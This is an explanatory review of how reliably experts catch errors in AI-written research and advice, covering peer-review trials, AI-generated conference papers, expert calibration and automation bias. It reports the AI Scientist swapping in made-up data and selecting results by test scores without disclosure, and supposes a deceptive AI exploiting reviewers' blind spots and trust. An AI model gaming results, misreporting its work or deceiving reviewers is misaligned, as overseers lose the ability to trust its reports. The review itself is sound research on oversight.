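The margin can shrink with any AI system that makes mistakes on hard problems. Good writing stops being a sign of correctness when a system writes well whether or not it is right. Selection happens only when systems are trained on approval or their outputs are filtered for it, and it can produce misleading arguments without any intention to mislead. Any fast system can produce a large volume of arguments, but the systems in both persuasion experiments were instructed to persuade, and Jones and colleagues explicitly allowed theirs to say false things. An ordinary assistant that checks its claims might do less harm at the same speed.

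A deceptive system would make each of these problems worse, because it could choose which errors to make. In the invented example, reviewers catch 69% of flawed arguments when the flaws are a natural mixture. A system that could predict which flaws they miss could use only subtle ones, and reviewers would catch 20% of them from the start. Testing the reviewers on honest mistakes would not reveal this weakness.

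An AI could exploit a good track record. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some advisers gave four correct answers in a row, each confirmed by feedback, and then argued for a false one. They persuaded participants in 96% of those cases, though there were only about two dozen, all on questions where participants had been least sure. Participants could not tell a mistaken adviser from a dishonest one. When an adviser had been instructed to be wrong every time, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely.

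## How many errors reviewers find in papers by people and by AI

How much AI weakens expert review depends partly on how well review worked before. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many they report. Reviewers typically found a third of the serious errors or fewer, even though the errors were in their own field and people had written the papers.

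### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial of propranolol, a heart drug, for migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, they found about a third of the major errors. Two in three missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

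The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, 221 of whom replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and 16% of reviewers mentioned none. Godlee's team had hidden the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses they found. This is evidence against the idea that signing makes reviewers more accurate, though signing a referee's report carries much less risk than signing off a diagnosis.

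The largest trial also used the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 of them to one of two kinds of training or to none. Each reviewer received three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on failures of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, and the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to about 3.

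| Trial | Reviews returned | Serious errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 29% to 33% |

An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, so review can work better than these percentages suggest. In Baxt's trial, 117 reviewers recommended rejection, 67 asked for revision and 15 recommended acceptance. The 15 who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%, so the verdicts depended on what the reviewers noticed.

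However, all the manuscripts in these trials were flawed, so the trials give no false alarm rate. Selective journals reject most submissions, and without sound papers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the rejection came from reviewers recognizing flawed papers rather than from a habit of rejecting.

Journals usually ask two or three referees to review a paper, but the extra referees add less if they notice the same errors. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of allocating patients to treatments.

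Planted errors may also differ from the ones authors actually make. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Those deficiencies were mostly missing information, which is easier to overlook than a wrong statement, so this lower figure is not directly comparable with those for planted errors.

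Training improved reviewers' error detection slightly and temporarily. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers found about 3 of the nine major errors after a workshop or a self-taught course, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the gain may have come from greater severity.

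Later reviews of the evidence on training reviewers are no more encouraging. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though its four trials varied widely. It also reports that untrained *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on each paper. They might have scored higher with more time, but few referees can spend much longer on a paper.

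### Flawed papers and inconsistent verdicts

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested journals instead of individual reviewers by sending 304 of them versions of a fake paper in which a molecule from a lichen inhibited the growth of cancer cells. The data did not support the conclusion, and he meant the flaws to be obvious. By the time he published the results in *Science*, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The rest were still reviewing it or had not replied.

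Critics objected that Bohannon had sent the paper only to open-access journals that charge authors a fee, which earn money by accepting papers. Michael Eisen, a cofounder of the open-access publisher PLOS, argued that the problem was peer review in general and that subscription journals shared it. Bohannon did not test subscription journals, so the study does not show whether they would have done better. Some of the journals he tested came from a list of suspected "predatory" publishers. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on that list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a directory of open-access journals. *PLOS ONE*, which charges fees, rejected the paper after the most thorough review of any journal.

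The acceptance figure therefore mostly measures how these businesses behaved. Bohannon's other counts tell us more about reviewers. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 36 of them sent comments that recognised any of its scientific problems. Editors at 16 of those 36 journals accepted the paper anyway, and reviewers who find errors can't protect readers if editors ignore them.

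NeurIPS has twice tested whether its verdicts are repeatable by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on about a quarter of 166 papers, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 experiment covered 882 papers and had nearly the same result. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 experiment in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* and calculated that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 52% of the time, compared with 75% if the other had accepted a quarter of papers at random.

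*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites the 2021 result as evidence that whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. The result supports that, but the experiments do not measure how many errors reviewers miss, because committees also judge novelty and importance, about which competent people disagree. If another committee would have rejected half of the papers a committee accepts, then acceptance is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good.

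### Three questions about AI-written papers

Researchers have tested whether readers can recognise AI-written research, whether reviewers accept it, and whether reviewers notice its flaws. A paper can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a referee might correctly guess that a machine wrote a sound paper, or reject a flawed one for being dull without noticing the flaw.

The best-known early study tested only whether reviewers could recognize AI-generated abstracts. In 2023 Catherine Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 medical papers and had it write an abstract for each. Reviewers who knew that some abstracts were generated identified 68% of those and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. ChatGPT had not seen the papers, so it invented the results. Nobody could have discovered this from an abstract alone, because a plausible invented figure looks the same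 as a measured one. The reviewers found the task surprisingly hard and described the generated abstracts as vague and formulaic. Current systems write much better, so the 68% figure is out of date.

Whole papers contain other clues to whether AI wrote them. *Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers that leading venues had accepted on the same problems. It counted patterns such as figures that no other section mentions, claims with nothing leading up to them, and citations listed without comparison. These counts identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. The best software that judges only wording did so in 68.7%, and AI reviewers that read the full text did no better than that software.

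Human referees seem to dislike the same patterns. In ICLR submissions, Oh and colleagues' measures separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Language models could not write whole papers in 2017, so the patterns are partly signs of weak human writing. When Oh and colleagues told a model about the patterns and asked it to revise, the scores improved but the reasoning did not. Their method, which allows only changes that the experimental records support, closed 63% of the gap left by the best other revision method. Authors can therefore remove these patterns, honestly or dishonestly, so referees may not be able to rely on them for long.

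### AI papers at conferences

The first clear test of whether reviewers would accept AI-written papers came at ICLR in 2025. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had built the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes and runs code, analyses the results and writes the paper. Lu and colleagues, who include its developers, report submitting three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the consent of the organisers and the conference's leadership. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones.

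One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper that passed. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

According to the journal account, published in *Nature* in March 2026, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each of three submissions independently has a 70% chance, the chance that at least one gets in is 97%. The researchers had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, keeping papers that fitted the theme, were formatted correctly, and rested on code that implemented the idea and ran without errors. Nobody edited the text or the experiments. After their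 own review, the researchers concluded that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Machine learning professor Jakob Macke told the Science Media Center Germany that some scientists do not regard the accepted paper as properly peer-reviewed, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The experiment therefore shows that a fully AI-generated paper could satisfy workshop reviewers who were on the alert. It is weak evidence about error detection, because the researchers did not choose papers with known flaws, and their filter had removed the crudest errors, which were common in papers from an earlier version of the system. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), by Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart, examined seven manuscripts from that version and found missing or misplaced figures, repeated material, and a section that still held the placeholder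 "Conclusions Here". One manuscript claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 seconds to 115. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, adds that four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. Referees would have caught the placeholder easily, but they could have caught an invented number only if it contradicted something else in the paper.

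Main conferences have accepted AI work too. In 2025 ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main programme. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports that human experts had to check Zochi's work before it moved from ideas to experiments, before it moved to writing, and at the end. ACL's reviewers saw the paper only after these checks, so its acceptance is a poor test of whether reviewers can catch an unsupervised system's errors.

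The best evidence of errors that got past reviewers at a main conference is a count of invented citations. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found more than 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Anyone can expose an invented citation by searching for it, so the reviewers of those papers missed something well within their competence. An invented citation suggests that the authors used AI somewhere, but it does not show that AI did the research. The count also leaves out rejected submissions, so it can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch invented citations.

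AI may also have written some of the reviews at these conferences. The same article cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Acceptance by a recent conference therefore tests human experts less directly than the planted-error trials did, because reviewers in those trials had no help from AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest why error detection could get worse even if reviewers' skill did not change. In their mathematical model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to be accepted, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on quick signs of merit. Careless reviewing makes acceptance-oriented work more rewarding, and a flood of such work makes careful reviewing more burdensome. Under some conditions, the community settles into either careful or careless habits, and small reforms fail to move it from careless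 to careful ones. The model's numbers are not based on data, but reviewers do face a heavy workload. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and collected 76,139 reviews, nearly four for each paper.

### What the manuscript leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, of Carnegie Mellon University, studied whether papers by AI systems were wrong and where the evidence of the errors could be found. They tested Agent Laboratory and the version of the AI Scientist that had produced the workshop paper. They invented a research problem so that neither system could reproduce the answer from its training data. In this problem, a method must learn a hidden rule for sorting rows of coloured shapes.

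In one experiment the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a legitimate method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a smaller selection or with data it had made up, not by looking at the test answers, and some of the resulting papers did not mention the replacement.

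In another experiment, the researchers gave the AI Scientist five candidate projects to choose from, each with scores on training, validation and test data. Researchers are supposed to consult test data only once, at the end, because picking the result that does best on it produces winners by luck. When all the scores agreed, the system never chose the weakest project. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the weakest project had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. Its internal scoring used test results, so it was automatically p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best.

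Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could find such flaws. The result does not measure how well human experts would do. The auditor received equal numbers of flawed and clean projects and instructions on what kind of flaw to look for. With only the manuscript, it was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it also had the code, the intermediate results and the logs of the system's decisions, it was right 81.5% of the time.

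Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the study that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, breaks the results down by type of flaw. Its overall accuracy figures were slightly lower, at 51.4% and 74.0%.

| Flaw | Manuscript only: detection rate | Manuscript only: false alarm rate | With logs and code: detection rate | With logs and code: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
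| Poor choice of test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best-looking results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the manuscript alone, the overall detection rate was almost the same as the false alarm rate, so the auditor's verdict carried almost no information. This is partly because of how the researchers built the test. The flaws in the second and third rows occurred too rarely on their own, so the researchers inserted them. They inserted the test data flaw by altering the code and the logs, and if they left the manuscripts unchanged, no reader could have found that flaw from the manuscript alone. The flaws in the first and last rows arose naturally, and the auditor did slightly better than chance on those. A stronger auditor,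 or a specialist suspicious of a 100% score, might do better still.

These results still show a weakness that affects human readers too. A referee who follows every step of a paper checks whether the reported results support the conclusion, but does not see the discarded runs, the dataset that the system swapped for an easier one, or the four candidates out of five that the paper doesn't describe. The conclusion can be wrong because of something the author left out, even if every sentence in the paper is true and every inference is valid. A written proof differs because the whole argument is on the page, however hard it may be to read.

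Human authors also leave things out, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that all of these flaws have long been common in human research. But referees can now assume less about the author. A person who ran the experiments has usually seen the discarded runs, knows which dataset they used, and can answer questions about it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe research in which nobody had that knowledge. They set groups of AI agents to work on five areas of optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They argue that publication depends on authors checking their work before reviewers do, and that this first check is missing when authors produce more than they can review. In a survey they cite, 46% of the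 scientists who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code for any research that an AI system has carried out by itself. Even with those files, the preprint's auditor raised false alarms on 30% of clean projects. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, it would flag 78 of them and 270 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. Someone would have to check the flags against files that are often much longer than the paper. Luo and colleagues suggest using AI to read the files, which raises the separate problem of how far to trust AI systems as reviewers. The files would also not help if a system kept misleading records.

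### A fair comparison of human and AI errors

None of these studies compares how often the same reviewers catch human and AI errors. The planted-error trials used human-written papers, and the workshop experiment used three AI papers with no known flaws. Luo and colleagues used no human-written papers. In Kusumegi and colleagues' study of preprints, referees gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with complex prose, but nobody established which of those papers were wrong.

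An experiment could test whether AI writing makes errors harder to find. Researchers could plant serious errors in sound studies, then have a person and an AI system each write up the same flawed studies. Reviewers would receive one version at random without knowing its source. If they missed more errors in the AI version, the cause would have to be the writing, for example the even polish that Tao thinks removes the traces of difficulty. Researchers would also need error-free copies of both versions to compare false alarm rates.

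A second experiment would use the errors that human and AI authors make naturally. Researchers would collect papers by both on the same topics and, before any reviewer saw them, identify the errors by rerunning the code and reading the records. This would test whether AI errors are harder to find, which an experiment with planted errors cannot do. After reviewing each paper, reviewers would also have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote it, because they might have read it more suspiciously if they thought it was AI-written.

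Such a study would need to be fairly large. If reviewers catch a given flaw 30% of the time in human papers and 20% in AI papers, researchers would need about 300 reviews of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Schroter and colleagues collected more than 300 reviews for each of their papers.

If reviewers detected a smaller share of AI errors than of human errors, at the same false alarm rate, that would show they are worse at finding AI errors. Giving some reviewers the logs and code would help to explain why. If those reviewers found both kinds of error equally often, the manuscript had lacked information they needed, and journals could fix the problem by requiring it. If they still found fewer AI errors, even with as much time as they wanted, those errors would be beyond their competence, and requiring more material would not help.

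## Whether experts know when their judgment is unreliable

Reviewers miss many errors, but they could still decline to judge arguments beyond their competence if their confidence fell whenever their accuracy did. Psychologists have studied the link between confidence and accuracy for decades in doctors, forecasters and other professionals, but only recently in people who check an AI system's work.

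### Ten cases at 90% confidence

Suppose a pathologist diagnoses ten slides and is 90% sure of each answer. If the pathologist is well calibrated, about nine answers will be right. If only seven are right, the pathologist looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten slides are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated pathologist would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore need many judgments, usually from many people.

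Good calibration does not guarantee that an expert knows which cases to decline. Imagine two more pathologists, each right about seven slides out of ten. One is 70% sure of every slide. The other is certain about five slides, all correctly, and 40% sure of the other five, two of them correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the one with varying confidence can send five slides to a colleague and pass on all three errors. Statisticians call this quality resolution and measure it as

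resolution = Σ *n*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² / *N*

where a person gives *n*ₖ answers at confidence level *k* and gets a share *a*ₖ of them right, *N* is the total number of answers, and *a* is the share right overall. The pathologist who is 70% sure of everything scores 0. The other scores 0.09, out of a possible 0.21 for someone who gets seven in ten right.

### Where intuition earns trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders and nurses who judged well under pressure, expected to disagree about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and when the expert has had long practice in it with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders, for example, can learn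 the signs that a building is about to collapse. Share prices already reflect public information, so traders cannot learn to predict them from it.

Experts cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition came from skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, and that confidence often depends on whether the available information is consistent, whatever its quality. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but his certainty did not fade. An AI-written argument is usually consistent on the surface, so it could produce the same certainty in a reviewer whether or not it is sound.

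Referees don't read every line of an argument with equal care. They should reason through it instead of trusting their intuition, but their sense that a step looks fine helps decide which steps they check. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5, an error they could catch with one addition. About half the students at top American universities made this kind of error, and up to 90% did at somewhat less selective ones.

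Few kinds of expert review clearly meet both conditions.

| Kind of review | Regular cues? | Does the reviewer learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a routine step in one's own area of mathematics | Yes | Often within minutes, by trying an example or asking a colleague |
| Reading scans for cancer | Mostly | Within weeks if the patient has a biopsy, otherwise late or never |
| Refereeing a paper | Partly | Rarely, and often years later |
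| Judging whether a new AI model is safe to release | Weakly, since each model differs from the last | Seldom, because months without an incident may reflect luck |

These entries are inferences from the two conditions, but they roughly fit a 1992 review of professions by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss. Shanteau found expertise among mathematicians, physicists and livestock judges, and poor performance among psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and other parts badly. Auditors, for example, may judge hard data such as unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. A safety assessor looking for something a developer's argument conceals has a task closer to detecting fraud.

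Feedback can also mislead experts about their own accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting them. A referee whose rejection ends a line of research has a milder version of this problem, because if the paper was right, nobody goes on to show it.

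AI-written arguments also weaken the condition of regularity. If Kontorovich is right that the familiar signs of quality cannot separate good AI papers from bad ones, referees' experience is no longer a reliable guide to these papers, but referees may keep the confidence that experience gave them. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about specialists who judge problems that only look like those in their own field.

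### How well confidence follows accuracy

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on close to 30% of those occasions. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the next day whether they were right. According to Kahneman and Klein, they do better with routine temperature and rainfall than with hail, and they typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence.

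Political forecasting has neither advantage. Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Kahneman and Klein note that these experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, because no amount of skill would make such events predictable. That explains the experts' low accuracy but not their overconfidence, since well-calibrated experts would have answered an unpredictable question with probabilities near the middle of the scale.

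In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and after each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

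A doctor who relied on their own confidence would seldom have declined a hard case. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. The doctors did ask for more reference material when the case was harder, so they noticed some of the difficulty even though their confidence ratings hardly changed. The study used only two hard cases, and choosing cases that most doctors get wrong makes overconfidence look larger than it is in everyday practice.

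Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right, so an expert's confidence is better evidence than a novice's that an answer is right. But when the experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong, and their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as poorly as non-experts' confidence did.

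People can also mistake a feeling of expertise for knowledge. In one experiment in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which, including "annualized credit", the researchers had invented. People who rated their general knowledge higher claimed to know more about the invented terms, whatever they actually knew. The pattern remained in another experiment, where the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be fictitious. The researchers also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable. Those people were then more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More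 Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*.

These participants felt expert, but the researchers had not recruited them as specialists. The same three researchers also pooled 17 studies and found that true expertise gives modest protection against claiming false knowledge (OBHDP, 2024). This protection matters when a referee of AI-written work meets an unfamiliar lemma or citation and has to decide whether they have forgotten it or the system made it up. A referee who feels at home in the field may too readily assume they have forgotten it.

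Feeling expert may also make people less open to other views. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, report six experiments in which making people feel expert also made them more closed-minded. They attribute this to a social norm that entitles experts to be dogmatic. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018 and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. The evidence for the effect is therefore weak, and it comes from people made to feel expert in experiments, not from practising specialists.

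### Confidence in an answer and confidence in one's checking

Experts who are overconfident in their own answer resist the AI, while experts who are overconfident in their ability to check its reasoning approve what it proposes. A doctor who is too sure that a patient has pneumonia will dismiss software that correctly suggests a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who has no diagnosis in mind but is too sure of spotting any mistake in the software's reasoning will approve a wrong diagnosis. The same doctor can be overconfident in both ways. Critics of expert review sometimes suggest that AI persuades experts exactly where they are overconfident, but this is true only of overconfidence in checking.

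Researchers can measure experts' confidence in their own answers separately from their confidence in their ability to catch errors. For the first, they ask for an answer and a confidence rating before the expert sees the AI's answer. For the second, they can ask reviewers what share of errors they expect to catch and compare that with the share they catch. Reviewers who expected to catch 80% but caught 44% would be overconfident by 36 percentage points.

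Meyer's doctors, Tetlock's forecasters and Han and Dunning's experts rated their own answers and had nobody else's argument to check. Participants in Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiments also rated their own answers, and those who were more confident in their first answers were harder to persuade. Ottati and colleagues' closed-minded participants would presumably be harder to persuade too. Atir and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence in checking, because recognising an invented term is part of checking a text, but their participants had no argument to assess.

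Studies also link overconfidence to resisting AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the lay people's. But the tutors also overrode correct advice more often and scored lower overall, at 71.2% against 74.7%.

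Without the AI, the tutors had been no more accurate than the lay people. Their extra resistance therefore looks like misplaced confidence, though Chen, Li and their colleagues recorded people's decisions but not how sure they were. The tutors' average age was 22, so the result may not hold for people with long experience.

Experts are therefore harder for AI to persuade where they are overconfident in their own answers. They may still be easier to persuade where they are overconfident in their ability to check an answer, but researchers have studied this much less. The closest test is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output and raises an error if it is not. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, all with AI-written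 assertions, and asked whether each assertion was correct.

The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions but recognised only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One wrong assertion, for a function that returns the numbers two lists share, failed only when the first list repeated one of those numbers. In a follow-up study, ten programmers who thought aloud as they worked often compared each part of the assertion with the function's written description. An assertion can pass that comparison and still fail on an unusual input.

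AI-written explanations didn't help the programmers overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but their confidence rose from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25 with a poor one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a similar result, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It attributes this to people's difficulty in telling whether they have understood an argument or only read a fluent one. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers likewise became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them.

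People can approve a wrong answer without being overconfident in their own checking. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave 23 students and academic staff four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Participants who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right. The share of participants who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 points above that figure, and 13.8 points above the share who thought they could prove it. Some people therefore accepted an answer they did not think they could prove, which suggests they were trusting the AI rather than overrating their own checking. The study was a small pilot without a control group, so these figures are rough.

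Other evidence suggests that advice can reduce checking without harming calibration. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice for a planning task were less likely to include information that the AI had left out, and the researchers infer that these people had not checked its output thoroughly. But people's confidence in themselves still rose and fell with their accuracy, and advice did not change that relationship.

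None of these researchers asked specialists how many errors they expected to catch in AI-written arguments from their own field and then counted how many they caught. Kaufman and Murali measured confidence in checking, but their participants were programmers of mixed experience reviewing short functions. The twelve people with teaching experience in Dong and colleagues' study had relevant expertise, but they rated how much they agreed with the AI, not how sure they were that they had checked it properly.

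Those agreement ratings still offer some support for relying on experts' doubts. If one planted error and one correct score were picked at random, the raters would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time. A rater who did not object to an error may therefore still have agreed with it less than usual. An institution could ask reviewers for agreement ratings instead of a yes or no and send the lowest-rated outputs to a second reader. This would catch some errors that the first reader missed, but also raise more false alarms. However, the planted errors were within the raters' competence, and a reviewer may feel no doubt about an error they lack the knowledge to see.

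## What specialists do when an AI system confidently gives them a wrong answer

Researchers have studied doctors' responses to wrong AI advice in their own field more closely than those of any other profession. They typically show doctors diagnoses or risk estimates from an AI system, make sure that some are wrong, and compare the doctors' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Doctors are about one to sixty percentage points less accurate when the AI is wrong.

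### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS, whose categories run from normal to very probably cancer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

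When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

These figures also give rough error rates for the radiologists as reviewers of the AI. When a suggestion was right, any other answer meant wrongly rejecting it, so the inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of right suggestions and the very experienced about 18%. When a suggestion was wrong, a correct answer meant rejecting it, so the two groups rejected at least 20% and 45% of wrong suggestions. These are minimums because a radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. The inexperienced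 radiologists may have rejected wrong suggestions no more often than right ones, in which case their agreement with a suggestion was no evidence that it was correct.

If the two sets of scans were equally hard, the gap in accuracy between them shows how much the suggestions influenced the radiologists. But no radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the right suggestions helping rather than the wrong ones doing harm.

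In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Other physicians, who did not know which group a doctor was in, marked the reasoning. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

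The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group did as well on those three cases as the first group, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This trial also had no group working without AI.

### Mistakes the doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have reached it alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant followed every conversation and produced possible diagnoses, but showed them to the doctor in only 140 of the 260 consultations. The assistant made enough errors that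 the researchers did not need to plant any.

When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the assistant was wrong but its suggestions were hidden, the first diagnosis still matched in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore probably have occurred even if doctors hadn't seen them. The adjusted difference of 17 points suggests over-reliance, but its margin of error runs from about −3 to 37 points.

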